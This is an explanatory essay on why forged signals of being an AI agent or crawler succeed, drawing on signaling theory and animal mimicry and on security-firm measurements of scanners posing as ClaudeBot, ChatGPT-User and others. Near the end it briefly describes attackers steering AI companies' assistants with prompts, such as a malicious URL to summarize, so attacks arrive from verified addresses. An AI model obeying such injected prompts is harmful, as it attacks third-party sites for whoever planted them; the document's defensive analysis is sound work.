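Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, distinguishes the cost of producing a false signal from the cost of its consequences, such as punishment. Marsili adds that a deterrent has to be large enough to offset what the deceiver might gain. For a forged signal, both costs fit into one condition. Let

- V be the mimic's gain each time it uses the forgery
- K be the cost of obtaining the forgery
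- n be the number of uses before the forgery stops working
- q be the chance, per use, that someone catches the mimic
- F be the penalty each time.

Over n uses the mimic gains nV, pays K once and expects to pay penalties of nqF. Dividing by n gives the condition under which forging does not pay:

K/n + qF > V

Whether a signal stays honest depends partly on the value of what it unlocks. Suppose a stolen credential costs $200 and works 1,000 times, and each use carries a 1% chance of a $10 penalty. Each use then costs the mimic $0.30 on average, made up of $0.20 for the credential and $0.10 in expected penalties. If each use gains the mimic $0.10, forging loses money and the signal stays honest. If each use gains $1, the mimic makes $0.70 per use, or $700 over the life of the credential, and the signal fails.

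The condition does not include the honest sender's cost, which is consistent with the result of Számadó and colleagues. That cost matters only because genuine agents won't send a signal that costs them more than the privilege is worth.

The number of uses can matter as much as the price. The same $200 credential would cost a fifth of a cent per use if it worked 100,000 times, or if its buyer could share copies with 99 others. A signal is therefore a weak barrier if it is difficult to forge once but the forgery is trivial to copy.

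Unlike a fixed forging cost, a penalty can rise with the value of the privilege. If the receiver sets F above V/q, the expected penalty qF exceeds V, so forging has an expected loss at any value of V, even if the forgery itself is free. At a 1% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain, which means over $100 when a use is worth $1 and over $10,000 when it is worth $100.

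This result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that someone can collect the penalty. A $10,000 fine does not deter a mimic who is anonymous or has only $50. Some penalties don't need to be collected, as when receivers ignore a known cheat's future signals, but a mimic who can return under a new name escapes those too. If the receiver collects only one penalty in five, the penalty has to be five times as large.

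The condition also assumes that a mimic cares only about average gains and losses. A cautious mimic would give up sooner than the condition predicts, and a reckless one later. Mimics also differ in their costs and gains, so a signal that deters most of them may still attract the one with the lowest forgery costs or the most to gain.

In the worked example, the mimic keeps using the credential after each penalty and expects ten penalties over the credential's life. A receiver would do much better to cancel the credential at the first detection. With a 1% chance of detection per use, the credential would last about 100 uses on average and cost the mimic $2 per use, which would raise the mimic's total cost per use from $0.30 to $2.10. The signal would then stay honest at V = $1 without a larger penalty.

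Mistakes limit how large penalties can usefully be. Lachmann and colleagues point out that when animals punish cheats, a misread signal can do serious harm to an honest sender. If a website wrongly penalized one genuine request in 10,000, a $10,000 penalty would cost honest agents an average of $1 per request. Large penalties therefore require accurate detection, or they will drive away the agents the site wanted to admit.

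### Partly honest signals

A signal that fails the forging condition may still be useful. Game theorists distinguish three outcomes. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, or none, and the receiver learns nothing. In a hybrid equilibrium, one type always sends the signal and the other sends it some of the time, so the receiver learns something from it but can't be sure which type sent it.

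Spence's job market has a hybrid equilibrium when the wage increase of 1 exceeds what the degree costs a less able worker. Suppose that cost is 0.4 and half of all workers are able. In Wagner's solution, every able worker gets the degree, and so do half of the less able ones. Two-thirds of degree holders are then able, compared with half of all workers. Employers act on the degree only 40% of the time and otherwise pay everyone the average wage. A less able worker then gains 0.4 on average from a degree that costs 0.4, and so has no reason to prefer getting it or going without.

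In this model, making the degree cheaper reduces employers' trust in it but doesn't change the share of less able workers who get it. At a cost of 0.2, half of them still get the degree, but employers act on it only 20% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the forged credential. When forging costs $0.30 per use and success is worth $1, a mimic breaks even when receivers honor the signal 30% of the time. If success is worth $3, the break-even rate falls to 10%. These rates can arise when some websites honor the signal and others ignore it, even if no website decides at random.

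Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, proposed this kind of partial honesty as an alternative to handicaps in nature. Scientific American's *Hunger Game* gives their account of begging chicks, in which hungry chicks always beg, less hungry ones sometimes do, and parents sometimes feed a chick that begs but never one that doesn't. The article also describes a 1997 finding that full honesty can require signals so costly that both sides would be better off without them. Partial honesty avoids that problem because it can persist with cheap signals.

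Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, tested whether full or partial honesty is more likely to evolve. They used a game in which a child may be needy or healthy and a parent decides whether to give it a resource. The child can stay silent, send a low-cost signal or send one costly enough to support full honesty. They generated 1,000 versions of the game at random and let populations evolve for 50,000 generations. Partial honesty was the more likely result in the vast majority of versions. Full honesty did better only when both signals had very low costs.

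These simulations leave out mutation and chance, but Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria in a discrete signaling game*, added random events and found that populations could still reach partial honesty and remain there. In the laboratory game that Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) ran for *Communication without common interest*, people also developed partly informative communication, even though the signal cost too little to align their interests.

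A signal of being an AI agent may therefore become partly honest before it becomes worthless. This is an inference, because the simulations began with random populations, not with an honest signal that gradually became more profitable to fake. The decline may also be uneven. In one of Wagner's simulations, where workers and employers imitated whoever was doing well, the population never settled. Faking reduced trust until faking was no longer profitable, and trust then recovered until faking became profitable again. Pooling also remained possible throughout, so a signal could lose all its value permanently.

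In Kane and Zollman's game, partial honesty also requires that the receiver, a parent who knows nothing about the child, would keep the resource. A website that would admit an unknown visitor anyway has little use for a signal that is only partly reliable.

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) goes further, with a model in which signals have no fixed meaning. Simulated agents choose among 100 signals and decide whether to cooperate based on the signal they see. Signals that win cooperation spread, attract exploiters and lose their effect, and the population moves on to others. This turnover continues in games where agents benefit from exploiting a cooperator, and largely stops where they benefit most from mutual cooperation. A central question in the study of mimicry in nature is how receivers respond as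 mimics become more common.

### Three classes of signal

Signals also differ in what, if anything, makes them hard to forge. Some are physically tied to the trait they indicate, others are conventions that receivers police, and the rest are conventions that nobody polices.

When a spider shakes its web at a rival, the size of the shaking depends on the spider's weight, so a light spider cannot simply choose to shake like a heavy one. Biologists call a signal with this kind of physical tie an index. Chisausky and colleagues argue that most supposed indices can be faked, but only at a great disadvantage to the animal. A red deer could in principle grow a longer neck to deepen its roar without becoming a better fighter, but the neck would harm it in other ways, so K in the forging condition is high.

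They make an exception for signals that display the trait itself. A dance that takes great agility proves that the dancer is agile, but it is much weaker evidence that the dancer is good at finding food. A timed test for machines has the same limitation, because it shows speed but not who is in control.

Conventional signals have no such tie, so almost any mark could serve. A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights, yet it takes very little energy to grow. Other sparrows keep it honest by attacking birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Paper wasps also attack weak wasps that have the facial markings of strong ones. The honesty of these signals depends on qF, the expected penalty, and honest senders lose almost nothing.

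Lachmann and colleagues explain why peacocks don't use a badge that is easy to produce, as sparrows do. A sparrow can check a rival's bib by starting a fight, but a peahen cannot check a male's genes until she has raised his offspring, which is too late to punish him. Lachmann and colleagues predict that conventional signals that are easy to produce will work where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and that signals will otherwise have to be costly to produce.

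Policing has a long-term advantage over a high K. Senders always gain by finding easier ways to produce a signal, so a high K tends to fall. Receivers control the penalty and have little reason to lower it. But a penalty has to reach the right party, and Marsili points out that the internet often makes this harder. Many sources are anonymous, and people who repost a falsehood can deny endorsing it.

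A conventional signal that nobody polices is just a claim. It can stay honest if the sender has nothing to gain by lying. But when K is close to zero and there is no penalty, even a tiny V makes forging worthwhile. ClaudeBot's name is such a signal on any site that accepts the user agent string unchecked, but it becomes a policed signal if the site also checks the network address and blocks impostors.

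## What mimicry in nature predicts

Mimics usually succeed less often as they become more common, because receivers learn from being fooled. Biologists have measured this in butterflies, reef fish and nesting birds. Their results suggest how many impostors a receiver should tolerate before it stops trusting a signal, and who is harmed when it stops.

Biologists also speak of mimics and dupes, and they call the species a mimic resembles the model. In Batesian mimicry, named after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, a harmless animal resembles a toxic or dangerous one, so predators leave it alone. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* (2020) defines aggressive mimicry as a predator or parasite getting closer to its victim by resembling something the victim finds attractive or harmless. A scanner that passes a filter under ClaudeBot's name is like an aggressive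 mimic, because the site lets it in and the scanner may then harm the site.

### Why mimics do better when they are rare

A bird that eats a few toxic butterflies learns to avoid their wing pattern. If harmless butterflies with the same pattern become common, more of the bird's attacks end in a good meal, and it has less reason to avoid the pattern. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (2026) describes mimicry as less effective when mimics are more common relative to the species they copy. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence.

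*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* reports a field test with artificial butterflies. Some resembled *Adelpha iphiclus*, which probably has a defense against predators, and others resembled its imperfect mimic, *Adelpha serpa*. In Costa Rica, where the two species are about equally common, the mimicry failed and predators attacked the artificial mimics more readily. The predators there could evidently tell the two apart, and mimics were common enough to make the effort of distinguishing them worthwhile.

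A longer record fits the same pattern. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, analyzed 18 consecutive years of surveys near Noumea in New Caledonia. The snakes are non-venomous and come in black, banded and intermediate gray forms. More new snakes of a given form appeared in years when that form was unusually rare, and fewer when it was unusually common. The counts don't directly show that predators caused the changes.

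Protection may not depend only on the ratio of mimics to models. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (2008) simulated a predator that chooses its food as efficiently as possible, and found that protection depended on the absolute number of models. The mimics often did the models no harm. The paper points out that earlier experiments had kept the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics also meant removing models. This objection is relevant here because forged web requests don't remove genuine ones. But the ratio matters more directly to a website that is harmed by every mimic it admits than to the simulated predator, which was choosing what to eat.

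### Cleaner fish and their impostors

The closest natural parallel to privileged access comes from coral reefs. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a small fish that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish, which biologists call its clients. The University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Weird Science* describes groupers, snappers and eels visiting particular spots on the reef, where they hold still and open their mouths and gill covers. They let the wrasse swim in and don't eat it.

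The bluestriped fangblenny resembles a young cleaner wrasse, but it tears off scales and flesh instead of removing parasites. Cheney (2013), in *Cleaner fish coloration decreases predation risk in aggressive fangblenny mimics*, explains that a wrasse's blue and black colors keep predators from eating it. Fangblennies displaying those colors attacked predatory fish more often than when they did not display them. The disguise lets the fangblenny approach fish that might otherwise eat it.

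Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, tested whether the fangblenny's success depends on its rarity. In natural populations, fangblenny attacks succeeded more often where fangblennies were rarer relative to the young wrasse they mimic. The study was observational, so other differences between the reefs may have contributed.

Fangblennies also did better on reefs with more potential victims. Cheney and Côté suggest that each victim there meets a mimic less often and has fewer chances to learn to avoid it. A scanner that visits a million websites once each has a similar advantage, since each site has little chance to learn to recognize it. Unlike client fish, websites can compensate by pooling their records.

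Learning protects some clients. The false cleanerfish, another blenny that resembles the cleaner wrasse, fools large predators and occasionally young wrasse into posing for cleaning. According to *Who Resembles Whom?* (2013), the same client may pose and get bitten several times in quick succession before it starts avoiding the blenny. Experienced clients can tell the two species apart and will avoid or attack the impostor.

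How often a mimic cheats also depends on its other options. In some places the false cleanerfish feeds mainly on tubeworm tentacles, and it bites other fish's fins when food on the seabed is scarce. People may likewise turn to forging agent signals when website owners block easier ways to get access.

The impostors' attacks harm the genuine cleaners. Cheney (2011), in *Cleaner wrasse mimics inflict higher costs on their models*, found that young wrasse did less cleaning when fangblennies were nearby, and less still when the fangblennies were more aggressive. The apparent reason was that clients made fewer visits to cleaning stations where mimics attacked often. The wrasse lost meals, and the clients that stayed away missed a chance to have their parasites removed.

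### When a receiver should stop accepting a signal

A client fish can err by admitting a mimic or by turning away a cleaner. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published acceptance-threshold models of this trade-off. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) explains that the best policy depends on how often the receiver meets each kind of party and what it gains or loses by accepting or rejecting them.

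In the simplest case, all the signals look identical, so the receiver has to accept every sender or none. Let

- p be the share of senders that are genuine
- B be the value to the receiver of serving a genuine sender
- C be the harm that one mimic does.

If turning everyone away is worth zero, the receiver should accept when

pB > (1 − p)C

The share of mimics, 1 − p, must therefore be below B/(B + C). Suppose a website gains 1 from serving each genuine agent and loses 20 to each mimic. The limit is then 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If 4 of every 100 visitors are mimics, the site gains 96 from the genuine agents and loses 80 to the mimics, for a net gain of 16. With 5 mimics, it gains 95 and loses 100, so it should withdraw the privilege.

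The limit varies enormously with the harm:

| Harm from one mimic, when a genuine agent is worth 1 | Largest tolerable share of mimics |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

A website can therefore tolerate many impostors if it only serves visitors pages in a tidier format, but almost none if it gives them access to customers' accounts.

Batesian mimics can be much more common, because rejecting a genuine signal harms the receiver more than accepting a false one. Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 20 from eating a toxic one. The bird should avoid their shared pattern as long as more than 1 in 21 of the butterflies with it is toxic, so up to 95% could be harmless mimics. Similarly, an online shop that would lose many customers by shutting out a genuine search crawler has a large B, and may do best to admit many impostors too.

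When the receiver withdraws a privilege, most of those who lose it can be genuine. In the example with 5% mimics, the website saves only 5 for every 100 visitors it turns away, and 95 of those visitors are genuine agents. If access was worth 2 to each of them, they lose 190 in total. Neither the site nor the mimics who caused this loss have any reason to take it into account.

Receivers can often do better than accepting everyone or no one, because mimics usually differ a little from the genuine senders they copy. In Reeve's models, the receiver chooses how close a resemblance to demand. A stricter threshold keeps out more mimics but also rejects more genuine senders. Suppose the website adds a check that 99% of genuine agents pass and only 10% of mimics do. If 20 of every 100 visitors are mimics, about 79 genuine agents and 2 mimics get through. Mimics are then about 2.5% of those admitted,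 which is below the limit, so the privilege is worth keeping, and would be until mimics made up about a third of all visitors. The drawback is that the site turns away one genuine agent in 100.

Animals mostly behave as these models predict. Scharf and colleagues, who include Reeve, reviewed 361 papers that cited the models. Among the 45 that based a hypothesis on one of the predictions, 79.5% reported results that agreed with it, 11.4% reported partial agreement and 9.1% reported disagreement. Honeybees, for example, let more bees into the hive, from their own colony and from others, when nectar is more plentiful and robbery does them less harm. Predators attack imperfect mimics of the venomous coral snake less where coral snakes are common. The evidence comes mainly from insects, though, especially colonies that recognize their own members.

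In one of the exceptions, paper wasps that had a parasitic wasp in their nest made more errors of both kinds, although the theory predicted they would become stricter. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may be manipulating the wasps' ability to discriminate. An AI system that reads a visitor's messages to decide whether to trust the visitor could have a similar weakness if the messages can change how the system judges.

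### Eggs with individual signatures

Some birds have evolved a defense that makes a good copy of one female's egg useless in most other nests. The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in the nests of small warblers. Its chicks usually outcompete all the host's own young, so hosts benefit from recognizing foreign eggs and throwing them out. The cuckoo finch has evolved eggs that resemble the hosts'. In several host species, each female lays one type of egg throughout her life, but the color and markings vary greatly from female to female. A cuckoo finch egg that matches one female's eggs can therefore stand out among another's.

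Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared this defense with another, inspecting each egg more closely. They studied three warbler species in southern Zambia, measured the color, brightness and pattern of the eggs, and combined these into one measure of how much any two eggs differed. They also placed eggs from other nests of the same species among a female's own to see which ones she removed.

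The tawny-flanked prinia had the most varied eggs, with an average difference of 0.65 between females, but it noticed only fairly large mismatches. The red-faced cisticola had the least varied eggs, at 0.38, and was the best at spotting small mismatches. The rattling cisticola was intermediate on both. When Spottiswoode and Stevens simulated cuckoo finches laying at random, the prinia's and red-faced cisticola's strategies gave them about the same advantage. The estimate for the red-faced cisticola is less certain because only seven real cuckoo finch eggs from its nests were available.

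Signatures can even defeat a nearly perfect copy. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied the African cuckoo, which lays in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo. The cuckoo's eggs are such good copies that the researchers sometimes overlooked one until it hatched. In 114 experiments, they swapped one of a drongo's eggs for another drongo's and watched whether she rejected it. They used the results to simulate cuckoos laying in random nests, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. Cuckoos as a population lay the full range of drongo eggs, but an individual cuckoo can't match her egg to those in the nest she chooses.

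Even this defense produces mistakes. In six of the experiments, drongos appear to have thrown out one of their own eggs, and in four of those six they left the foreign egg in place. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (2026) finds that hosts can make fewer errors when signatures fall into distinct categories. Zitting cisticola eggs, for example, come in six combinations of background color and markings that a person can tell apart.

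Mimicry may also hurt harmless bystanders. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues found that the adult female cuckoo finch resembles harmless weaver birds (*Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, 2015). Her prinia hosts have generalized defenses, not just ones aimed at her, so the weavers probably face some of the hostility she provokes.

The egg studies suggest that signals of individual identity should resist mimicry better than signals of type. If every AI agent proved its type in the same way, a mimic who learned to forge that proof could use it at every website. A mimic who forges one agent's identity gets only the privileges that agent has earned, and a website can cancel that identity without shutting out other agents. An individual signature therefore lowers n in the forging condition, the number of times a forgery works, so the effort of forging is spread over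 fewer uses.

An individual signal is not enough if it is as easy to copy as ClaudeBot's name. The drongo can also compare a suspicious egg with her own. Lund and colleagues note that typical examples of signatures come from systems in which the receiver and the model belong to the same species. A website has no such reference of its own for an unfamiliar agent, so it needs someone else to supply a reliable record of what the genuine signal looks like.

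### Green beards and secret handshakes

Sometimes a signal helps cooperators find one another. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, enables them to recognize the mark in others and makes them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins later illustrated the idea with a green beard, which gave the effect its name. The gene can spread because carriers help only each other. But a mutant may grow the beard and help nobody. It still receives help without spending effort on others, so its descendants can replace the helpers.

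The economist Arthur Robson examined a similar problem in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His "secret handshake" is a signal that players can send without any loss. Players who know it behave one way toward each other and act like the rest of the population toward everyone else. Their success lasts only if no player can gain by sending the signal and then behaving differently from the others who send it.

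The handshake can last in a coordination game. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A population in which everyone chooses B is stuck, because anyone who switches to A alone earns nothing. Handshakers can choose A with each other and B with everyone else. They earn 2 from each other and 1 from the rest, so they spread. A mimic who sends the signal and then chooses B earns nothing from a handshaker, so the mimic has no reason to fake the signal.

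In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player always does better by exploiting a cooperator. Suppose players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Everyone defects at first. Then handshakers appear, who cooperate only with each other. When they make up a tenth of the population, they earn 1.2 on average while everyone else earns 1, so their numbers grow.

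A mimic now learns the handshake but always defects. While handshakers are still a tenth of the population, the mimic earns 5 from each of them and 1 from anyone else, for an average of 1.4. Mimics therefore spread faster than handshakers. Once mimics outnumber handshakers by more than two to one, handshakers earn less than the players who never used the signal, and cooperation collapses. Robson concluded that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, players can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently.

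Robson was more optimistic about players who meet repeatedly, and argued that the handshake then seems to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". Repeated play lets a player retaliate against a partner who cheated last time. Online, the player must also recognize that partner, and a handshake shared by all cooperators does not distinguish one from another. AI agents that trusted any other AI agent would therefore be easy to exploit unless they could also track individuals.

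### Where the comparison with software fails

Software can copy a signal perfectly and at once, while animals evolve a resemblance over many generations. Lund and colleagues note that high-fidelity mimicry is rare in nature. An experienced client fish can learn to spot a false cleaner by looking more closely. A copied user agent string is identical to the original, so a website has to check something else, such as the network address.

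The speed of copying also weakens the feedback that keeps mimics rare. Fangblennies become more common only as fast as they breed or move in. One person with a script can send a million forged requests in an afternoon, pushing the share of mimics far above what a website can tolerate before its owner notices. The script can also stop suddenly, leaving the owner suspicious of a signal that is mostly genuine again.

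Mimics online can also choose their targets deliberately. Spottiswoode and Stevens note that cuckoo finches lay in nests regardless of the type of egg there, which is a large part of why egg signatures work. The drongos' predicted rejection rate of 93.7% is roughly what a host would achieve with 16 equally common types of egg and cuckoos that picked nests at random. A cuckoo that could inspect the nest and then lay a matching egg would succeed every time. A person can copy any signal in this way if it is visible and easy to reproduce. An individual signal therefore protects an agent online only if seeing it isn't enough to copy it, as with a cryptographic signature.

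Mimics choose which sites to visit, so the average share of forged signals across the web can be a poor estimate for a single site. Even if only 1% of all requests under a crawler's name were forged, the share could be well above 4.8% at sites that hold passwords or payment details. The value of p in the acceptance rule must therefore be specific to the site and the privilege.

Unlike animals, websites can redesign the signals they rely on. A client fish cannot give trustworthy wrasse a new color, and a drongo lays the same type of egg all her life. A website can change its test overnight or start requiring a signature, and the company behind a crawler can publish the addresses it uses. These changes also affect genuine agents, because their developers have to support each new signal and any agent that hasn't caught up loses access. Websites also change their rules at different times, so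 a mimic can keep using an old signal wherever a site still accepts it.

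## Declared names and network addresses

A website usually recognizes an AI agent or crawler by searching the user agent string for its name, then applies the site owner's rule for that name. Owners also put these names in robots.txt, a public file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 of these files for *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* and found that 42,930 named at least one crawler linked to a language model. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so an owner who wants to block one also needs a filter, and the simplest filters look for the same name in the user agent string.

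Copying a name costs almost nothing and usually carries no penalty, so forging it pays even when the privilege is worth very little.

An Agent Card in Google's Agent2Agent protocol lists an agent's skills as well as its name. Nobody has to prove these skills, so a card can list ones the agent doesn't have. A signature on the card would show who published it, but not whether the list is true. The card also doesn't prove that a language model does the work, because a script or a person could answer the requests. A receiver can test a skill with a small trial task, but the result doesn't show who or what performed it.

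### Scanners that use crawlers' names

The ClaudeBot impostors that GreyNoise recorded in August 2026 belonged to a cluster of scanners using the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. Requests using six of the names, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, came from the same 824 network addresses in almost equal volume, which suggests a program working through a list of names. GreyNoise linked the requests by a fingerprint, a pattern in how software composes requests that identifies the program but not the machine running it.

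GreyNoise measured Anthropic's real crawler over the same period, July 28 to August 23, and the two behaved very differently:

| | Genuine ClaudeBot | Scanners using the six names |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for robots.txt | 12% of its traffic, more than for any other path | none |
| Requests for password and key files | none | the main target |
| Network address | within Anthropic's published range | outside every range the four companies publish |

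The impostors' ClaudeBot string was identical to the real one. Blocking them by network would also have been difficult, because their 824 IPs were spread across 795 blocks of 256 addresses.

A scanner could easily correct one of these differences by fetching robots.txt first, which takes one extra request per site. But it cannot stop requesting password files without defeating its purpose. Behavior that serves the mimic's purpose is therefore better evidence than a difference it simply failed to correct.

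Some of the forged names were not real crawler names. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions under "Google-Extended", a term that site owners put in robots.txt to keep Google from using their pages to train AI. No Google crawler sends it, so a site can reject any visitor using that name without further checks. The scanners sent two Amazon crawler names even more often, in strings that don't match the ones Amazon documents. Whoever ran the scanners probably copied the names from a list without verifying them, and had little reason to, since a wrong name is as easy to send as a right one. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another case, in which a single actor used the names of 32 AI bots to hunt for credentials.

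Mimics also use the names of personal agents, which act for individual customers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October 2026 under the name of a widely used consumer agent. The visits were credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of them as visits from all the genuine agents that Cequence, a security company, counted across five industries that week.

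About one in seven genuine agent visits in Cequence's sample went as far as booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, so an agent at a sign-in page is not suspicious in itself. The marketplace's visitor stood out because it visited only the sign-in page and every visit returned an error. The errors don't show whether the declared name helped. It may have got the requests past a filter before the login form rejected the passwords, or the site may have blocked the requests outright.

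### How much of the traffic is forged

Estimates of how much traffic falsely claims to come from AI crawlers and assistants run from about 2% to more than 80%. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) and DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* use traffic data from the two companies, which both sell bot protection. Forrester's *81.8% of My “AI Assistant” Traffic Was Fake* is based on the logs of a single new website.

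| Source | What it covers | Forged share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security, July 2025 | 16 AI crawlers' names, two weeks, many sites | 5.7% |
| HUMAN Security, July 2025 | ChatGPT-User alone | 16.5% |
| DataDome, February 2026 | PerplexityBot, the name with the highest forged share | nearly 2.4% |
| Forrester, 2026 | names of AI assistants, two weeks, one site | 81.8% (27 of 33) |

Much of the gap comes from the small number of genuine visits. Scanners try even unknown sites, while an assistant fetches a page only when a user's question leads there. Forrester had not promoted the site, and it received six genuine fetches. On a site with 10,000 genuine fetches, the same 27 forgeries would have been about 0.3% of the total. Forrester warns that the figure is a baseline for one site, not a finding about the web.

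A single campaign can also distort an average. If Cequence had pooled the attack on the marketplace with that week's genuine agent visits, about 60% of the total would have been forged.

HUMAN's average depends heavily on ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages while someone is using ChatGPT. Almost all of the roughly 2 million forged requests a day claimed to come from it. The number of forged requests stayed steady while genuine ChatGPT-User requests varied between about 9 and 12 million a day, so the forged share rose when genuine traffic fell.

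DataDome's largest counts of forged requests were 16.4 million under Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's collector of training data, and 7.9 million under ChatGPT-User, both higher than its count for PerplexityBot. These are small shares of the requests under each name because both names have so much genuine traffic. DataDome handled 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February. If half of them came in February and a quarter of those used the Meta-ExternalAgent name, a little under 2% of the requests under that name were forged.

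HUMAN found that 16.5% of requests claiming to be from ChatGPT-User were forged, while DataDome's figure must have been below the 2.4% it found for PerplexityBot. The two companies have different customers and measured seven months apart, but HUMAN's method may also explain part of the difference. HUMAN counted a request as forged if it came from outside OpenAI's published addresses. Nearly all the requests it counted as forged came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI's real fetcher also uses, and some came from addresses right next to OpenAI's own.

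HUMAN interprets this as careful deception by people who know that many sites check addresses only roughly. But some of the requests may have been OpenAI's own, sent from addresses missing from its list. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which studies attacks on the internet, once found unlisted addresses next to OpenAI's published ranges and judged that they belonged to OpenAI. The three neighboring addresses that HUMAN gives as examples also all end in zero, as addresses do after logging software blanks their last part for privacy. If that happened to some of HUMAN's records, genuine requests would have looked forged.

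The measured share of forged requests also depends on how thoroughly doubtful cases are checked. Forrester's script sorted requests into verified, forged and unverifiable. Of 20 that claimed to come from CCBot, the crawler of the nonprofit Common Crawl, it marked 4 as forged and 16 as unverifiable. Forrester then looked up who owned the addresses and whether Common Crawl had ever captured the site, and concluded that all 20 were forged, which raised the share from 20% to 100%.

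The security companies have a commercial interest in reporting a large problem. HUMAN claims in its report that its own product blocked 99.89% of the forged traffic. But the companies' figures could either overstate or understate the problem. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, points out that sites which pay for protection may attract more attacks. However, about 60% of DataDome's customers also have a basic filter in front of it, which removes some bots before DataDome can count them.

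Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*, reports that 79% of 300 surveyed leaders in US financial services said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. That figure doesn't measure how many such requests each company received.

### Whether the name gets a visitor in

None of these counts measure how often a forged name works. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* comes closer. The company's researchers sent a request under ChatGPT-User's name to 698,214 websites; 79.7% let it through without a block or a challenge, and 17.8% stopped it. DataDome concludes that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an attacker posing as one.

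In June 2026 DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and according to Rijo, 65.3% of them let in all ten. Many of the sites that admitted the fake ChatGPT-User may therefore admit almost any bot, so the test doesn't show that the name got it in. The 17.8% that blocked it didn't necessarily recognize a forgery, because some owners block the real ChatGPT-User by name. To find the sites where a forged name gains access, a better test would send each site the same request with and without the name, then count the sites that admitted only the named version.

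### Checking the address

Site owners can check a visitor's declared name by comparing its network address with the list that the named crawler's operator publishes. Anthropic lists 216.73.216.0/22, a range of 1,024 consecutive addresses. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon also publish lists. Forrester's core comparison takes about fifteen lines of code, but a working version also has to match each name to the right list. OpenAI, for example, has separate lists for GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and its search crawler.

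An address check is much harder to defeat than a name check, because a mimic who fakes an address never receives the site's replies. To pass, the mimic has to control a machine inside the published range or get the operator's own system to send the request.

Breaking into an AI company's network is difficult, but an attacker can sometimes steer its system just by typing a prompt. DataDome's *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026) documents an attack on a tourism site that came from a verified Meta address under the name Meta-ExternalAgent, and another on a financial news site's database that came from a documented OpenAI address under the name GPTBot. In a similar case, DataDome thinks the attacker asked Perplexity's assistant to summarize a web address containing malicious code. If attackers steered these systems, the identity claims were true, but someone outside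 the company chose the target. The attacker gives up some control this way, because the site's reply goes to the AI company and the attacker sees only what the company's system passes on.

A rough address check offers much less protection. Some sites verify only that a request comes from the right hosting company, such as Azure, where anyone can rent a machine. Blocking individual addresses doesn't help much either. HUMAN describes an attack on one blog that used more than 10,000 addresses belonging to a single content delivery network, a company that delivers web pages from machines in many places. The attacker sent over 7,000 requests a day, and 61% of the addresses sent only one or two requests in total.

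### Where the address check fails

A site has to keep its copies of the lists current. In March 2025 Google began refreshing its lists daily instead of weekly, after large network operators asked for a change. PPC Land reports that Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in one update in August 2026, without a changelog. A site using the old copy would have lacked two-thirds of Apple's addresses and could have turned the real crawler away. Some operators' lists may also be incomplete. Of 36 requests that claimed to come from Perplexity's crawler, 24 failed Forrester's check, but others have documented Perplexity fetching pages from unlisted addresses, so Forrester couldn't tell how many of the 24 were forged.

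Checking an agent's network address against a list published by its developer doesn't work when the agent runs on its user's own computer or phone. Such an agent uses the same address as the user's other traffic, and the developer can't publish a list of every customer's home connection. The check also can't distinguish such an agent from a script on a home computer.

Agents that run in the cloud can be just as hard to separate from other software on the same networks. Abu-Fadel reports that 99.3% of sampled requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, came from cloud and content delivery networks. Where many customers share an address, a site that allows it in order to admit one agent also admits the other customers' traffic.

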